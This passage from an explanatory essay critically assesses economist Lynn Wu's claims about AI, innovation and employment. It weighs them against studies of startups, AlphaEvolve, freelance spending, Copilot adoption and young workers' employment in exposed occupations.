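Wang and Wu found that AI for discovering opportunities, combined with prototypes, helped produce first releases, particularly in industries where many startups fail. AI for optimizing existing work produced more updates to existing products when combined with controlled experiments, in which a firm shows different versions to different customers. The opposite pairings had either no clear benefit or a negative effect.

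Their headline figure needs correcting, however. They report that one standard deviation more AI capability goes with 1.8 more software products at startups one standard deviation above average in lean practices, or 20 percent of the usual nine a year. But 1.8 is only the additional effect of having both. The same regression gives −2.7 for AI alone, so the total effect of more AI at such a startup is −0.9. Their own footnote adds up the effect of increasing both practices by one standard deviation:

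−2.694 (AI) + 0.998 (lean method) + 1.791 (both together) = 0.095

That is a tenth of a product, or about 1 percent. AI and the lean method still count as complements, because the test requires only that AI work better with the method than without it. On these figures, AI starts to help only at startups about 1.5 standard deviations above average in lean practices. The reported 25 percent cut in development time seems to have the same problem.

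Other results in the study are more favorable. In a regression without the interaction, more AI is associated with about one additional software product a year, and startups that used lean methods released more software after adopting AI, while the others saw little change. To address reverse causation, Wang and Wu use the number of AI policies in each startup's province, which a single startup can't control. The resulting estimates have the same sign but are so much larger that the researchers don't rely on their size. The evidence that lean methods improve the return on AI is fairly good, but the size of the total gain is unclear.

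Wu's advice to firms follows from these studies. Her 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article with Sam Ransbotham is titled *Can AI Help Your Company Innovate? It Depends*, and she told Knowledge at Wharton that firms shouldn't use AI for everything. Wang and Wu warn investors and policymakers that encouraging adoption without regard to how firms use AI may bring limited or even negative returns.

### Problems without a known answer

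In Wharton@Work's *Rethinking the Labor Market in the Wake of AI* (June 2024), Wu said that training an AI system requires examples of both the input and the correct output, such as photographs labeled as cats. The hardest problems in the world have no known output, she said, so they "cannot be solved yet" by AI.

AI has since solved problems of this kind. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write candidate programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models build on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. The new method could not have been a training example, because it had not been found before.

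Wu's description fits supervised learning, but AI can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and receives a score for each. Its developers need a way to recognize a good answer but don't have to know one in advance. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this method because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, with the proof checker Lean verifying its attempts.

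Checkable proofs are therefore a favorable case, but controlled experiments and prototypes can also test answers that nobody knew beforehand. These tests are slower and less reliable than a proof checker, since customers may like a product for a month and then abandon it. A drug for a disease with no existing therapy must ultimately be tested in patients, which is slower and more expensive still. Lou and Wu's finding that AI helped less with such drugs may therefore hold up better than Wu's general claim, although their data predate current models.

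Even when software correctly confirms that a proof about an encryption method is valid, the check doesn't show whether the proof's assumptions match how banks or governments use the method. Judging that takes people who understand both the mathematics and the systems that depend on it.

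## Which workers and firms Wu expects to gain from generative AI

Wu extrapolates her forecasts about generative AI from her research on robots. In June 2024 she told Wharton@Work that generative AI was "too new to know" about, but that she suspected it would affect labor in a similar way to robots. Several studies published in 2026 provide evidence on parts of her forecasts.

### What she predicted

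In a 2023 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Wu said that large language models target middle-skill work, particularly programming and writing. ChatGPT makes experts faster, but it does so largely by taking over work they used to delegate to people below them. She was sure that new middle-skill jobs would appear, just as social media had created the social media manager. Her examples included robot technicians and prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for language models. She worried about how fast the existing workforce would have to retrain. The move from steam to electricity took 30 or 40 years, so many workers could retire before they had to change. She expected this transition to take five to ten years.

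She gave Bradlow a slower timetable the same year, also for Knowledge at Wharton, saying it would be "a decade or two" before the real impact of generative AI was visible. The two statements are hard to reconcile. She also told him that robotics was at least ten years behind AI. Language models can learn from what is already on the internet, while training data for robots has to come from recording people and robots working together, which is expensive. On that view, AI would affect manual workers later than office workers.

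In 2024 Wu said that people whose work complements AI would be in greater demand and would probably earn more, while AI might replace people who mostly do what it is good at. If AI could do 60 to 70 percent of someone's daily tasks, she said, the employer might still need that person, but for a very different job. These two groups overlap, since 60 percent is already most of the job. Whether a firm can separate the automated tasks from the rest probably matters more than the percentage. Chicago Booth Review gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to outperform them within five or ten years. Hospitals now use AI widely to read scans, but they are short of radiologists, partly because the population is aging. Someone still has to check a finding against the patient's history and sign the report.

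In June 2025 Wu said that "the biggest problem is that the career ladder is being broken" in Good Morning America's *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025). She expected graduates to struggle in the short run but to be fine in the long run because they are "AI natives". In April 2026 she discussed manual work in Wharton Business Daily's *How AI Is Reshaping Blue-Collar Work and Skills* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton says the episode is about how AI is changing blue-collar responsibilities and creating new openings for judgment, adaptability and problem-solving.

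### The broken career ladder

Robots reduced the number of middle-skilled workers and managers in the Canadian firms. Wu argues that this leaves people in low-skilled jobs with fewer positions to move up to, and that moving straight to high-skilled work takes long training. This matters to employers because many people accept low pay at first in return for a chance of promotion.

Suppose an entry-level job pays $4,000 a year less than another job the worker could get, but a promotion after three years would bring $30,000 in extra pay over time (the figures are invented and ignore interest). The worker gives up $12,000 over the three years. If the chance of promotion is one in two, the expected extra pay is $15,000 and the job is worth taking. If there are fewer mid-level jobs and the chance falls to one in four, the expected extra pay is only $7,500, less than the worker gives up. The firm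 then has to pay more, motivate people in some other way, or accept staff who see no reason to try hard.

Wu predicts that workers without prospects will turn to unions, and she said in 2023 that a lack of prospects explained the organizing at Amazon warehouses and Starbucks. This is the weakest step in her argument, because she offered no evidence that either company had fewer promotions to give or that this was why its workers organized. People also join unions over pay, schedules and safety.

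The evidence for the earlier steps is better, at least for robots. In *Career Values and Labor Market Shocks*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024) estimated what workers in different parts of the United States could expect to earn over their careers, including from moves into better-paid occupations. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered this figure by about 1.3 percent. Lower wages explained about three-fifths of the fall, and worse career paths just over a third.

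Pinar Yildirim, a Wharton economist and co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that the decline often looks like "a missing middle rung of the career ladder", with fewer moves from junior jobs into supervision and management. The team used more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017. Workers with six to 20 years of experience lost the most, and areas with more robots saw similar declines across education levels. That result is less favorable to graduates than Wu's Canadian findings, in which firms with robots hired more high-skilled people. Both findings can be true because the average for an area also includes people at firms that lost business to firms that adopted robots.

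The study also suggests that frustration may affect how workers vote. A one-standard-deviation fall in career prospects was associated with a 0.67-point increase in Donald Trump's vote share.

### Why language models may differ from robots

The robots in Wu's study left people with planning and with manual tasks that need versatile hands. Language models can't do manual work, but they can draft, summarize and write code, which is what many firms give new graduates to do. They could therefore remove entry-level white-collar jobs rather than mid-level ones. Firms that use them might not hire some workers at all, whereas factories with robots can hire workers but leave them no way to move up. Those firms might later run short of experienced people.

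Wu's term "middle-skill" hides this difference. The Canadian study counts a junior programmer with a bachelor's degree as high-skilled, the group that grew. But Wu also says ChatGPT takes over work that senior people used to delegate, which implies that this programmer is at risk. The newer studies mostly fit that explanation better than they fit the skill categories.

### Freelancers

Firms can stop buying freelance work without laying anyone off, so substitution should appear early in freelance spending. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used spending records from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works, for thousands of firms between 2021 and 2025. He studied firms that already bought work through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT came out. More than half of those buying in spring 2022 spent nothing on the marketplaces in spring 2025. Across the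 sample, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

Stevens then compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers. Relative to the least reliant firms, the most reliant cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised the AI share by 0.8 points. His main estimate is that these firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each $1 they cut from freelance work. That doesn't quite match his other figures, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about 5 cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving he reports implies 4 or 5 cents. The next most reliant group spent an extra 30 cents per dollar cut, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably somewhere between the two groups' results.

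Neither number measures the cost of replacing a worker. The most reliant firms were picked because they spent at least 75% of their money on freelancers in one quarter of 2022. A share that extreme will tend to fall later, with or without AI, and these firms' freelance spending had already fallen between late 2021 and early 2022. Some may have hired employees to do the work instead. Despite its title, the study has no payroll data, and Stevens says it doesn't show whether AI reduces total employment.

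The direction of the result fits Wu's 2023 forecast about writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. Wu put programming in the same group as writing, but AI seems to replace some programming work and complement other programming work.

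### Young employees in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employees is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Wu's doctoral adviser, Brynjolfsson, and two colleagues, Chandar and Chen. They used records from the payroll company ADP through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while it grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose.

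Firms mainly hired fewer young people. Separations of young workers fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere, so layoffs don't explain the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also came close to testing Wu's distinction between complements and substitutes. They used Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models, which separates those where the AI does a task for the user from those where it helps the user do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of automating use in an occupation. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher growth for workers over 40, by 1.5 to 2.4 points, but had no clear relationship with growth for young workers. The classification is a rough guide, because a conversation that automates one task can still make a worker's other tasks more valuable, as with the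 insurance adjuster's files. The pay data also don't support Wu's guess that workers who complement AI will earn more. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The evidence better supports her emphasis on tacit knowledge. She told Bradlow in 2023 that the more workers know that nobody has written down for a machine, the safer they are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on such knowledge, even after controlling for education.

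The authors don't claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9 when they control for the share of workers with degrees. Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT's release, though they later fell well below their earlier position. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

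Another possibility is that young people suffer most when firms stop hiring, because they are the ones looking for a first job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022.

### Did firms that adopted AI hire fewer people?

If AI is responsible, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Effects on users' earnings and hours were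 close to zero, and the estimates rule out average changes larger than 2 percent.

A US study of more than 21,000 firms, by Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, looks even better for AI. Entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent at the companies that invested most in AI, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Humlum cites this as evidence against the idea that AI is replacing entry-level jobs, but growing companies may have more money for both AI and new staff. Bradlow raised the same objection to Wu's robot results.

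In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, where Dillon works. In January 2023 GitHub began selling these firms Copilot, an assistant that suggests and explains code. A large company can't adopt such a tool until its lawyers, security staff and buyers approve it, which is easiest when they already have a contract review scheduled. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, so they should have nothing to do with a firm's hiring plans. A year later, firms with an early review were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

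Their technical hiring was also 7.6 percent lower. Only some firms adopted because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that their technical hiring fell by 29 percent, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. Hiring of experienced software engineers held steady, and so did hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers, whose jobs involve less coding. Layoffs didn't rise.

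They also found that adopters had been hiring faster than other firms before Copilot came out, so a simple comparison like Ramp's can miss a fall in hiring. But much of the slowdown in hiring had causes other than AI. Between 2022 and 2024, monthly hiring rates fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent even at firms that never adopted Copilot.

The Danish and Copilot results conflict less than they seem. The lost hires amounted to less than 0.2 percent of the average firm's workforce per quarter, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in technical headcount after a year. The Danish study also covers many occupations where chatbots may do less of the work than Copilot does in programming. Its records end in December 2024, and the Copilot data end in June 2025, before the business versions of rival coding tools such as Claude Code came out, so neither study measures the effects of more capable systems since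 then.

### Middle-skilled workers or junior graduates?

The Copilot study is the strongest evidence that language models reduce hiring of junior staff in a job that usually attracts graduates. This finding matches Wu's remark about senior people giving ChatGPT the work they used to delegate, but it differs from her robot study, where high-skilled employment grew and middle-skilled employment shrank.

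Workers without degrees are affected too. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the jobs most exposed to AI lost employment while the least exposed gained, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30. The gap was smaller in occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees. So experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

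Neither study isolates middle-skilled workers as the Canadian study defined them, so Wu's forecast about them remains largely untested for language models. The two studies do suggest that being new to a job exposed to AI is a bigger risk than having a particular level of education.

There are early signs of the new work she predicted. In Denmark, about 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent at other workplaces. These tasks were added to existing jobs and are not yet the new occupations she had in mind. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. That is mildly encouraging for her "AI natives", although people often change occupation because the new job pays better.

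### Her advice to firms

Wu told Wharton@Work that AI can do the work of managers who check when people arrive and tell them what to do. She expects demand to rise for managers who coach, and for managers who know both their industry and what AI can do. Managers with both kinds of knowledge resemble the drug researchers who got the most from AI because they knew both fields. Her robot study provides evidence for the decline in supervision, but it didn't measure whether firms wanted more coaches.

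She also advises firms to offer job security, because people who think they will lose their jobs to AI won't experiment with it honestly. She expects firms whose culture permits failure to outperform rivals in the same industry. The Danish survey offers some support for the general idea that the organization matters. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied the chatbots and trained workers, 28 percent of workers used them daily, compared with about 7 percent where employers did none of this. But the survey didn't test job security, and even doing all three had no detectable effect on earnings or employment.

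Wu says firms should retrain experienced workers because their knowledge stays valuable after their old tasks disappear. Her example is an excellent programmer who doesn't need help with code but could use the time saved to design better software. Firms in the Copilot study moved in this direction, hiring about 13 percent fewer experienced software engineers from outside but filling as many of these positions from within. This suggests that knowledge of the firm had become relatively more valuable.

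This advice mostly helps people who already have jobs. A firm can promise its staff security, retrain its experienced workers and still stop hiring graduates. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, so if firms hire fewer juniors now, there will be fewer experts in ten years. A single firm has limited reason to train juniors, because competitors can hire them away. Wu's call for new kinds of jobs that combine existing skills with AI addresses the problem, but she hasn't said who would pay for the training.

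### Her advice to policymakers

Wu told Bradlow that governments should have large-scale evidence of harm before making significant policy changes. She said people had predicted that robots would destroy 40 to 50 percent of jobs, but her study found the opposite at firms that bought robots. Her caution about acting on forecasts is reasonable, and it applies to her own forecasts too.

But good evidence can take longer to produce than the transition she describes. The main Canadian employment data ended in 2015 and the journal article appeared in 2021, a delay longer than the five years she gave as the low end for retraining. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that helps by tracking employment by age and AI exposure every month, though it can't show how much of any change AI caused.

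Wu's case for waiting is also stronger for restrictions on AI than for help with retraining, because retraining is useful whatever is causing the slowdown in hiring. Yildirim points out that many existing programs start only after someone has lost a job, so they don't help people whose careers have stalled. They also don't help graduates who haven't been hired in the first place.
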